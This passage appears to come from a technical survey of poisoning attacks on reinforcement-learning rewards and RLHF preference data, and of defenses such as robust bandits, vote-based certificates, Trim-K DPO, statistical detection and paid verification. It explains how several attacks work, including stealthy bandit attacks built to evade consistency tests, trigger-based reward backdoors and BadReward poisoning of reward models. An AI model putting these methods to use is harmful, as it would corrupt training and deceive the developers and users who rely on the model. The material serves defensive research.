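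*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) improved the bound to about $\sqrt T + C$ for finite environments, again without knowing $C$. For linear MDPs, the paper's only method that matches this bound is too slow to run, and its efficient method has a bound of about $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$. With a million episodes and a $C$ of 1,000, the first expression is 2,000 and the second is about 31,600.

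A learner working from stored data cannot retry a suspicious action. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) let the attacker alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records. They prove that in a linear MDP with $d$ features, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by an amount proportional to $d\varepsilon$, even if the attacker changes only rewards. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can concentrate the changes on one part of the data. For example, if 1,000 records cover 50 actions equally, each action has 20 records. An attacker who can alter 1% of the data can change 10 records, which is half the records for one action.

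Their learner subtracts an allowance for possible error from each action's value, and setting that allowance requires knowing $\varepsilon$. They prove that no method can adapt to an unknown $\varepsilon$ when the data do not cover the whole environment. A defender with incomplete stored data therefore needs an outside estimate of the corruption, whereas an online learner can sometimes work without one.

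### Certificates by partition and vote

The ceilings so far limit a total or a share. Another kind of guarantee depends on the number of trajectories altered and holds however much the attacker changes each one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) developed it for offline reinforcement learning in *COPA*. The defender divides the stored trajectories into separate parts, trains one policy on each, and has the policies vote on the action in every state. Each trajectory belongs to a single part, so altering it can change only one policy's vote.

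Suppose 50 policies vote 34 to 16 for turning left. Each altered trajectory can switch only one vote, which reduces the lead of 18 by 2. After eight alterations the vote is still 26 to 24, so the defender can certify that no attack on eight trajectories would change this action. The number of alterations an action can withstand varies from state to state, and the defender can calculate it from the votes after training without assuming a ceiling.

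Certifying the total reward is harder because one changed action leads to different states, where the votes may be closer. The defender therefore has to follow every path that an attack of a given size could cause. Wu and colleagues also provide this calculation, and they found that pooling the votes from several recent time steps improved the certificates considerably.

The main drawback is that each policy trains on only a small share of the data. Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies tolerates only 24 altered trajectories. To tolerate changes to 1% of a dataset of 5,000 trajectories, the defender needs at least 101 policies, each trained on about 50 trajectories. A certificate also shows only that the attack did not change the action, which may have been a poor choice even without the attack.

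### Learning a defense by practice

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović trained an algorithm against simulated attackers instead of deriving one from a bound. Their agent is a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It predicts the best next action from a record of past actions and rewards, and the attacker corrupts the rewards in that record.

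The researchers first trained the transformer on clean records, then ran 20 rounds of adversarial training on 200 tasks at once. Each task had its own attacker, which learned to lower the agent's true reward, while the agent learned to identify the truly best action from the corrupted record. The attacker could interfere in a random 40% of steps and was penalized if the square root of the sum of its squared shifts exceeded 3.

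In the main test, the agent chose among five arms for 500 steps. The arms' true average rewards lay between 0 and 1, so an attacker that used its whole budget on one arm could shift that arm's recorded average by 1.2, more than the gap between any two arms. The table gives each learner's regret against an attacker trained specifically against it, under random shifts, and with no attack. The last two learners are tuned versions of methods designed to resist corruption.

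| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random shifts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without adversarial training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced regret under the attacks it prepared for, but slightly worsened performance when nobody attacked. It did not help against random shifts. Sasnauskas and colleagues think the transformer benefits from information that general-purpose algorithms lack about which tasks are likely. In these tasks, for instance, a reward of −2 is almost certainly false, because true rewards vary around their averages with a standard deviation of only 0.3.

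The protection depended on which attackers the transformer was trained against. The regret of a transformer trained only against simpler attackers rose from 22.8 to 88.1 under an adaptive attacker, which adjusts to the agent's past actions. A transformer trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1 under adaptive attack, but its regret was 21.3 even without an attack.

The advantage was smaller in a grid world with two goals. Under attack, the adversarially trained transformer earned 242, compared with 229 for a standard policy-gradient method that first practised for 100 episodes. Without an attack, the adversarially trained transformer earned 267, less than the ordinary transformer's 307. The training also needs a source of correct actions. When the second-best arm replaced the best one in 30% of the training examples, regret in the bandit test rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

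No theorem guarantees these results, and the comparison omits the algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues, which have proofs but no ready implementation. A defender who expects a particular kind of attack may prefer the trained agent, but there is more reason to want a proof when the kind of attack is unknown.

### Preference labels in a stored dataset

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) let an attacker corrupt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the preference pairs by flipping labels or altering the responses' features. Their method finds a set of reward models that could be correct given that much corruption, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. One component is an offline learner like the one from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Yang, Xu and Lai later listed the method among defenses against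 random noise, but its guarantee covers any choice of corrupted pairs, including a deliberate one.

### Preferences that arrive during training

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks people for comparisons as it learns. The agent uses an existing method, Preference-to-Reward (P2R), which compares each new trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory $m$ times. P2R then works out the difference in reward from the share of wins, using the Bradley-Terry model. It skips the comparisons if all the reward functions that fit the earlier answers already agree closely enough on that difference.

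The attack does not change the answers when a trajectory follows the target policy. For any other trajectory, it replaces them with the answers people would give if the trajectory's reward were 0. The target policy then appears best, and the agent stops trying anything else. In a grid world where moving right earned 0.8 on average and moving down earned 0.2, the attacked agent learned to move down. The number of trajectories the attacker had to tamper with grew more slowly than training time.

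For the defense, Yang, Lyu and colleagues assume that the attacker can change at most $C$ of the $m$ answers about any one trajectory. Robust P2R raises the observed share of wins $\bar o$ to

$$\bar o + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar o).$$

Suppose a trajectory would win 70 of 100 comparisons, but the attacker turns 10 of the wins into losses. The win rate falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the correction raises it to 0.636. The estimated reward difference is 0.85 without the attack, 0.41 with it, and 0.56 after the correction. If the attacker instead turns 10 losses into wins, the win rate rises to 0.80, and the correction moves it further from 0.70, to 0.818.

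Most of the protection must therefore come from asking more questions. The theorem requires

$$m \ge \frac{32\,C\sqrt d}{\alpha\,\epsilon_0},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve and $\epsilon_0$ is the required accuracy. For large $C$, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the ceiling.

In the experiment, the robust method under attack and ordinary P2R without an attack both chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million cases. The published formulas and settings give an $m$ of about 8 trillion and a $C$ of about 5 million, so the attacker could change only about one answer in 1.6 million. Ordinary P2R would probably have withstood that attack too, but the researchers did not report testing it under the same limit. The experiment confirms the theorem in a case where the attack is almost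 negligible. With human annotators, $m$ would have to be far smaller, and the theorem would not apply.

### Removing the pairs whose flips matter most

The robust form of DPO from Yang, Xu and Lai, called Trim-K Robust-DPO, relies on a ceiling of $K$ label flips. It builds on the fact that, in DPO with fixed features, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant amount. The length of that shift is the pair's impact score:

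$$s_i = \beta\,\|\phi(x_i,y_w) - \phi(x_i,y_l)\|.$$

An attacker cannot change this score by flipping the label. If the two responses have features (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), their difference is (0.5, −0.2). Flipping the label changes the difference to (−0.5, 0.2), which has the same length, 0.54. The defender can therefore compute correct scores from poisoned data. A label with a high score would do more damage if it were false, but it may still be true.

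Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them but gives them less weight. Trimming introduces two kinds of error compared with training on the full clean dataset. The defender loses genuine information in the removed pairs, and any flips among the remaining pairs still have their effect. With $N$ pairs, Yang and colleagues prove that together these errors change the average gradient by at most

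$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. The first fraction covers the lost information and the second covers the surviving flips.

This bound does not show that trimming helps, because the guarantee for Trim-K is never better than the one for ordinary DPO. Without any defense, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}/N$, and the first fraction already includes that sum. With 10,000 pairs, 100 flips, $\beta = 0.1$ and features of length at most 1, no score can exceed 0.2.

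| Scores | Worst case for ordinary DPO | Worst case for Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| 0.2 for the top 100, 0.02 for the rest | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |

Even in the second row, where trimming should be most useful, its bound is higher than that of ordinary DPO because it assumes the worst about the information in the removed pairs. If those pairs carried the same information on average as the others, removing them would do no harm, and only the surviving flips would have an effect. In the second row, that effect is at most 0.0002, a tenth of the worst case for ordinary DPO. The defender cannot check this condition without clean labels, so the case for trimming depends on where attackers place their flips, and on experiments.

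### How trimming performed

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained on clean labels, which is 0 when the two policies are identical. Some versions added a penalty for moving far from the reference parameters. The targeted attack is BMP-A, the greedy method described earlier, aimed at a policy opposite to the clean one.

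| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest scores | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, Trim-K removed every false label and left a distance of 0.018, the same as after trimming a clean dataset. Against the targeted attack, plain trimming did worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, which lowered the poisoned share of the data from 30% to about 25%. It also discarded nearly 28,000 genuine labels. An attacker who knows the rule and has access to the whole dataset could avoid flipping any pair that trimming would remove.

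The penalty produced most of the improvement against the targeted attack, reducing the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming lowered it by a further 9%. Using the scores to choose which pairs to trim helped, since removing the same number at random gave a worse result in all ten trials. On clean or randomly flipped data, random removal was slightly better than trimming by score.

Two existing methods show how much a defense depends on its assumptions. A correction for random flips reduced the distance to 0.010 when the flips were random, but increased it to 1.079 under the targeted attack. WDPO, designed for shifts in the population whose preferences the data reflect, did better than Trim-K against the targeted attack, with a distance of 0.103, but its distance was 0.096 even without an attack.

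Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. The distances below are based on only two responses per prompt, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
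| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Plain trimming never beat ordinary DPO here. With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty cut the distance by 40% to 61%, and trimming added little. With 5% flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack, at least doubling the distance on all three datasets. A defender therefore needs some idea of the attack's size before choosing any of these defenses, because a defender who knows only an upper bound can end up defending too strongly.

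The researchers also varied the assumed $K$ while keeping the true attack at 20%. Plain trimming generally got worse as $K$ rose, even though the guarantee holds only when $K$ is at least the true number of flips. On HH-RLHF, the distance grew from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when the defender assumed 32%. With the penalty, the choice of $K$ made little difference.

All the proofs require fixed features. In a preliminary test with a small neural network on top of fixed text features, the distance was 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with Trim-K added. Recomputing the outdated scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. Nobody has yet reported testing Trim-K on a language model whose own weights change during training.

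## Can poisoned feedback be detected, and what does checking it cost?

A defender can inspect feedback to detect an attack or to find and remove the altered records. Finding the records is harder. For example, if an attacker slightly lowers thousands of noisy rewards, their average can reveal the attack even though no single reward looks odd. A defender can also limit the harm without detecting the attack or finding the altered records, for instance by trimming.

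The table shows four signs of poisoning and how an attacker might avoid each one.

| Sign | Example | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual values | A reward of 1.4 where none should exceed 1 | Spread the change over more records |
| A shifted average | An action whose rewards average 0.1 too little | Alter too few rewards to measure |
| Disagreement between sources | An annotator who often contradicts the others | Control enough of the sources |
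| Large influence on the policy | A pair whose label would shift training a lot | Use many records with modest influence |

The exact ties that a minimum-cost attack leaves behind are a further clue, but noise easily hides them.

### How many rewards reveal a small shift

Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the defender already knows their clean average. The average of $n$ rewards then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. To keep false alarms at 5%, the defender raises an alarm only if the observed average is more than $1.645/\sqrt n$ below the clean one. To catch a downward shift of $\Delta$ with 90% probability, the defender needs

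$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+1.282}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{8.6}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a shift of 0.1, that is about 860 rewards. The table gives the number for other cases. These figures and the other estimates here for small shifts come from simple arithmetic, not published results.

| Shift | Known clean average | Average estimated from an equally large clean sample | Known averages, 1,000 tests at once |
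|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 860 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 86,000 | 171,000 | 268,000 |

The last column assumes a defender who tests 1,000 actions separately and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. Large environments need far more tests. *DARLING* (2026) describes a learner that checks for natural changes in its environment, with a separate detector for every reward and every transition at each step of an episode. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, there are 404,000 detectors. Under the paper's bound, which adds up their error probabilities, keeping the same 5% limit means each detector can have a false alarm probability of at most about one in eight million.

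The defender may never see 860 altered rewards, because an online attacker changes rewards only when the agent deviates from the target policy. The epsilon-greedy learner described earlier explores fewer than ten times in 10,000 rounds and about 21 times in a billion rounds. If the attacker lowers an arm's rewards by 0.1 and the defender has only ten of them, the test above would catch the attack only 9% of the time.

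UCB gives the defender more evidence of poisoning, because an attacker who wants fewer pulls of an arm has to lower its average further. After a million rounds, the shift in a better arm's average is at least about 11 times the standard error of that average, whether the attacker makes a small change or a large one. A defender who knew the clean averages would almost certainly detect this shift, but learners run bandit algorithms because they don't know those averages.

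Detecting individual altered rewards is nearly impossible when the shift is small. A threshold that flags the lowest 5% of clean rewards flags only about 6% of rewards that the attacker has lowered by 0.1.

### Testing rewards against each other

A defender who doesn't know the clean average can still check whether an arm's rewards are consistent over time. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose such a test. After each pull, the learner draws an interval around the arm's running average. With $K$ arms, the half-width after $n$ pulls of an arm is

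$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2 K n^2}{3\delta}}.$$

Without an attack, every arm's intervals all contain its true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner therefore raises an alarm if the intervals for any arm have no point in common. This keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most $\delta$ over a run of any length.

The experiments used $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With ten arms, the half-width is 0.36 after one pull and 0.056 after 100. Suppose an arm's first reward is 1 and its average falls to 0.5 after 100 pulls. The intervals then run from 0.64 to 1.36 and from 0.44 to 0.56. They don't overlap, so the learner raises an alarm. In simulations, the test detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability, usually before the learner had pulled the target arm many times.

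Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for someone who knows the test and its setting. For most arms, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from every reward, starting with the first, so the running averages stay consistent and the test detects nothing unusual. The attacker can't do this for the first arm the learner pulls, because they don't yet know how much to subtract. They leave that arm's first reward unchanged and later lower its running average only as far as the test allows.

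The attack succeeds with high probability if that first reward is less than $\beta(1)$ above the target's true average. If the gap is larger, no undetected attack is likely to force UCB or epsilon-greedy onto the target arm at sublinear cost. In the ten-arm experiment, $\beta(1)$ was 0.36, or 3.6 times the noise in a single reward.

The protection probably depends on the attacker not knowing the average rewards in advance. An attacker who knew them could subtract a fixed amount from the first arm's rewards too, and the test would again find nothing. Wang and colleagues also construct learning algorithms that choose more randomly, and a hidden attack on these almost always succeeds.

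### Comparing environments

A defender can also compare rewards across environments. Bouhaddi and Adi train an agent in several environments and assume that an attacker can't poison all the rewards in all of them. They calculate the variance of the observed rewards across environments and divide it by the variance expected without poisoning. If the ratio exceeds a threshold $h$, the defender concludes that there was an attack.

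The test misses some simple attacks. Suppose five environments should give rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a variance of 2.5. Lowering the first reward from 1 to −1 raises the variance to 5.3, so the ratio is 2.12. Lowering the last from 5 to 3 cuts the variance to 1.3 and the ratio to 0.52, so a defender who looks only for high ratios misses it. Subtracting 2 from all five rewards leaves the ratio at 1.

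The method also requires the expected clean reward in each environment. A defender who has those five numbers could expose all three attacks by comparing each number directly with the observed reward. Bouhaddi and Adi give no rule for choosing $h$ and report no false-alarm rate.

### Attacks designed to be inconspicuous

Researchers often call an attack stealthy because it makes small changes, without testing it against a detector. Qiu and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate the attacker's changes on the records that matter most to training. They measure this by a record's temporal-difference (TD) error, the amount by which the record contradicts the Q-values learned so far:

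$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_i',a') - Q(s_i,a_i).$$

The attacker may alter other parts of a record as well as its reward. If $\epsilon_i$ is the size of the change to record $i$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\epsilon}\ \sum_i |\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\epsilon_i^2 \le C.$$

The attacker's best changes are proportional to the TD errors. Suppose four records have TD errors of 9, 3, 3 and 1, and $C$ is 1. The attacker changes the records by 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, for a weighted effect of 10. Changing each by 0.5 uses the same budget but has an effect of only 8. The proportional attack makes a smaller total change, 1.6 instead of 2, but its largest single change is almost twice as big. It should therefore be harder to detect by testing averages and easier to detect by testing individual values.

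In a simulated walking task, the attack reduced the score of an agent trained with CQL, a common offline algorithm, from 3,718 to as little as 681. It did more damage than the strongest rival attack in 27 of 28 comparisons. Qiu and Li claim that it evades the best statistical and spectral defenses, but they report no test against any detector. A defender could try inspecting the records with the largest TD errors, since the attack increases those errors.

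Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, plant a backdoor by making small changes to the rewards in the agent's replay buffer, the store of recent experience from which it learns. The attacker doesn't know the agent's algorithm or how the environment behaves. It trains two neural networks, one to estimate Q-values under the false rewards and one to choose the smallest changes that make a bad action look best whenever the trigger is present. In Hopper, the trigger is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees, which a normally trained agent rarely reaches.

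With one setting, the backdoored Hopper agent scored 2% below a normal agent when the trigger was absent and 82% below when it was present. The researchers compared the size of the changes with the size of those made by three simpler attacks in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

| Attack | Score with trigger | Score without trigger | Change in triggered states | Change across all states |
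|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-distortion backdoor | 8 | 497 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Fixed penalty for non-target actions | 9 | 497 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| Highest and lowest possible rewards | 7 | 496 | 5.00 | 1.99 |
| Random changes | 16 | 490 | 9.99 | 3.97 |

The new attack changes rewards in the triggered states much less than a fixed penalty does, because it spreads the changes over many other states. Across all states, the changes are only 10% smaller than with a fixed penalty, so a test that pools rewards from the whole environment may have almost as much evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test a detector and leave detection to future work.

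Poisoning more records can expose a backdoor by lowering the agent's performance when the trigger is absent. *CS-GBA* (2026) poisons records with high temporal-difference (TD) errors. When the attacker doubled the share of poisoned records from 5% to 10%, the Hopper agent's score without the trigger fell sharply to 937. The owner could notice this drop without examining any rewards.

Statistical tests cannot detect some attacks. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes changes to an agent's observations that remain undetectable even when the attacker has a large budget. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward for an action is similarly undetectable, because the false rewards look exactly like true rewards from an environment where that action's rewards are lower.

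### Filtering preference data

Detection is especially difficult if the attacker never needs to falsify a label. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) presents an attack called BadReward on models that generate images from text. The attacker wants a trigger word to make the model add a chosen concept, so that a request for fruit, for example, produces strawberries. They slightly alter the pixels of an ordinary image until the reward model's internal features for it resemble those of a strawberry picture, then pair it with a worse image. Honest annotators prefer the altered image because it looks better, and their correct label teaches the reward model to favor strawberries.

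With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the attack made the chosen concept appear in up to 97% of images, though it failed for one of six concepts on one of the two models. In a small blind study, annotators chose the altered image by majority vote in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious.

The researchers also tried six automatic detectors. Four looked for unusual features, using either Mahalanobis distance (how far an example lies from the typical one, allowing for normal variation) or Isolation Forest (how easily random splits of the data separate an example from the rest). The other two used a reward model trained on clean data and flagged low scores. These two had some help, because the researchers chose to flag low scores knowing that the attack pushes images towards a concept the prompt doesn't mention.

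| Detector | Poison found at 1% false alarms | Poison found at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, preferred image | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest, preferred image | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis, difference between images | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest, difference between images | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward of preferred image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap between images | 1.1% | 4.5% |

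A detector guessing at random would find 1% and 5%, so several of these did worse than chance. Even the best result may be too favorable, because the clean and poisoned images came from different generators and the detector may have picked up that difference.

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned, the best detector at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones. Removing every flagged pair would reduce the poisoned share only from 2% to 1.6%. In a related test where the attacker also controlled the labels, poisoning 1.5% of the data was enough to produce the largest shift in the reward model's scores.

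Another filter, *SAFER* (2025), uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find problematic or influential annotations in a reward model's training data. The paper contrasts this with the recent filters COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, which rely on rules of thumb or combine several models. It also cites an attack that got past conventional defenses by flipping only 0.3% of labels.

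A defender can instead look for unreliable annotators. The usual way is to compare their answers with known correct ones, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no such answers, because honest annotators disagree. Yang and colleagues note that preference labels are noisy even without an attacker, since some comparisons are hard and experts are scarce.

If an honest annotator agrees with the majority 75% of the time, one who flips 10% of their labels would agree 70% of the time. With the same error rates as before, the defender needs about 680 labels from that annotator to notice the difference. If some honest annotators also agree only 70% of the time, no number of labels will be enough to tell them apart from the attacker by agreement rate.

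Filtering annotators can also change the data as much as an attack would. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators who answered inconsistently. This reversed the majority's judgment about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't express real preferences, so the filtered labels may be better. But a careful attacker would answer consistently and pass this filter.

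### Limiting harm without finding the attack

False alarms matter less if the response to them does little harm. *Bait* (2026) describes training AI agents with a defense that penalizes learning from a group of responses when a harmful reward function appears to have scored them. At first, the defense wrongly penalized as many as 75% of the harmless groups, but the agents still learned their ordinary task at about the same rate as without it.

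A defender can also block the behavior that poisoning produces. In tests of BadReward, a safety filter called Q16 reduced the share of accident images that contained blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected 75% of all images the model produced for those prompts. Neither of the two filters tested had much effect on harmless concepts such as strawberries, which they are not designed to block.

Certificates limit the harm from poisoning without having to judge which data are suspicious. Liu et al. (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much any small part of the data can affect the result. In their experiments, they could guarantee that performance would fall by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned. They report a corresponding figure of 0.008% for COPA,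 the voting method described earlier. A guarantee that allows performance to fall by half may not be enough for a system that has to be safe.

### Paying for true rewards

A defender can learn more by obtaining some rewards through a channel the attacker can't reach, such as an audit or a secure connection. Subtracting the true value of a reward from the recorded value of the same reward removes the noise. A single comparison can then reveal a shift of 0.1, which would take about 860 passive observations to find.

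The number of checks a defender needs also depends on which rewards they check. Suppose an attacker has altered 1,000 of a million rewards. A defender who checks records at random needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered reward. If the attacker changes the reward every time the agent deviates from the target, a defender can find the attack by checking just one of those deviations.

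Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, show how a bandit learner can use such checks without deciding whether an attack has happened. The attacker sees each pull and its reward, and can change the reward to anything between 0 and 1. Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, has two phases:

1. The learner explores the arms and pays for the true reward of every pull. It stops when it has identified the best arm with a probability of error of at most $1/T$.
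2. It pulls that arm for the rest of the $T$ rounds and ignores the rewards it receives.

The attacker can't affect the first phase because every reward in it is genuine, and the learner doesn't use the rewards from the second. If arm $i$ is worse than the best arm by $\Delta_i$, the expected number of checks is at most of order

$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

and the expected regret is at most of order $\sum_{i\neq i^*}\log T/\Delta_i$, the same as without an attack. These bounds hold even if the attacker corrupts every unchecked reward.

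With nine arms that are each 0.1 worse than the best, the formula gives about 12,400 checks for a million rounds, ignoring constants. At a minute per check, that is about 207 hours. A billion rounds would need only about 18,700 checks, because the number of checks grows with the logarithm of training time. But if the gaps were 0.01, the formula would give 1.24 million checks for a million rounds, so the learner would have to check every round.

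Secure-ETC has a small chance of continuing to explore until training ends. Secure-UCB avoids this by mixing checks into UCB, with bounds of the same order. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no learner can restore regret of order $\log T$ if its number of checks grows more slowly than $\log T$. The number of rewards an attacker must alter to succeed also grows as $\log T$, and UCB resists every attack whose number of altered rewards grows more slowly.

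A fixed limit on checks weakens the protection. If the learner can make at most $B$ checks and the attacker has no budget limit, the worst-case regret over $K$ arms is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$ after $T$ rounds. With ten arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this bound is about 32,000, ignoring the constant. It is consistent with the result for Secure-ETC, because in the worst case the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are too small for $B$ checks to resolve.

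If the attacker has a limited budget $C$ and must choose its changes before seeing each pull, the learner can combine a few checks with a corruption-robust method. Secure-BARBAR, an extension of BARBAR, first collects up to $B/K$ true rewards from each arm. It then prevents later estimates from straying far from these verified averages. Ignoring logarithms, its regret from the attack is at most of order

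$$K\min\left\{C,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{B/K}}\right\}.$$

With ten arms, a million rounds and 100,000 checks, the second term is 10,000, so the checks would improve the bound once $C$ exceeds 10,000. But with a 1% allowance for each of the two kinds of error, the omitted logarithms multiply this term by about 63, and the bound on regret rises above a million, which is more than the learner could lose. The theorem is therefore of little use for training runs of this length. For an attacker who sees each pull, Rangi and colleagues describe a similar method that requires knowing $C$, and leave the case of an unknown $C$ open.

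Their results cover only bandits, and they leave environments with several states to future work. Preference labels are also hard to check because the defender can't buy a true label, only another opinion. Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are flipped and two honest annotators agree on 75% of pairs. A second annotator would contradict about 375 of the 500 flipped labels, but also about 2,375 honest ones, so only 14% of the contradicted labels would be flipped. Relabeling would be even less useful against BadReward, because honest annotators usually choose the label the attacker wants.
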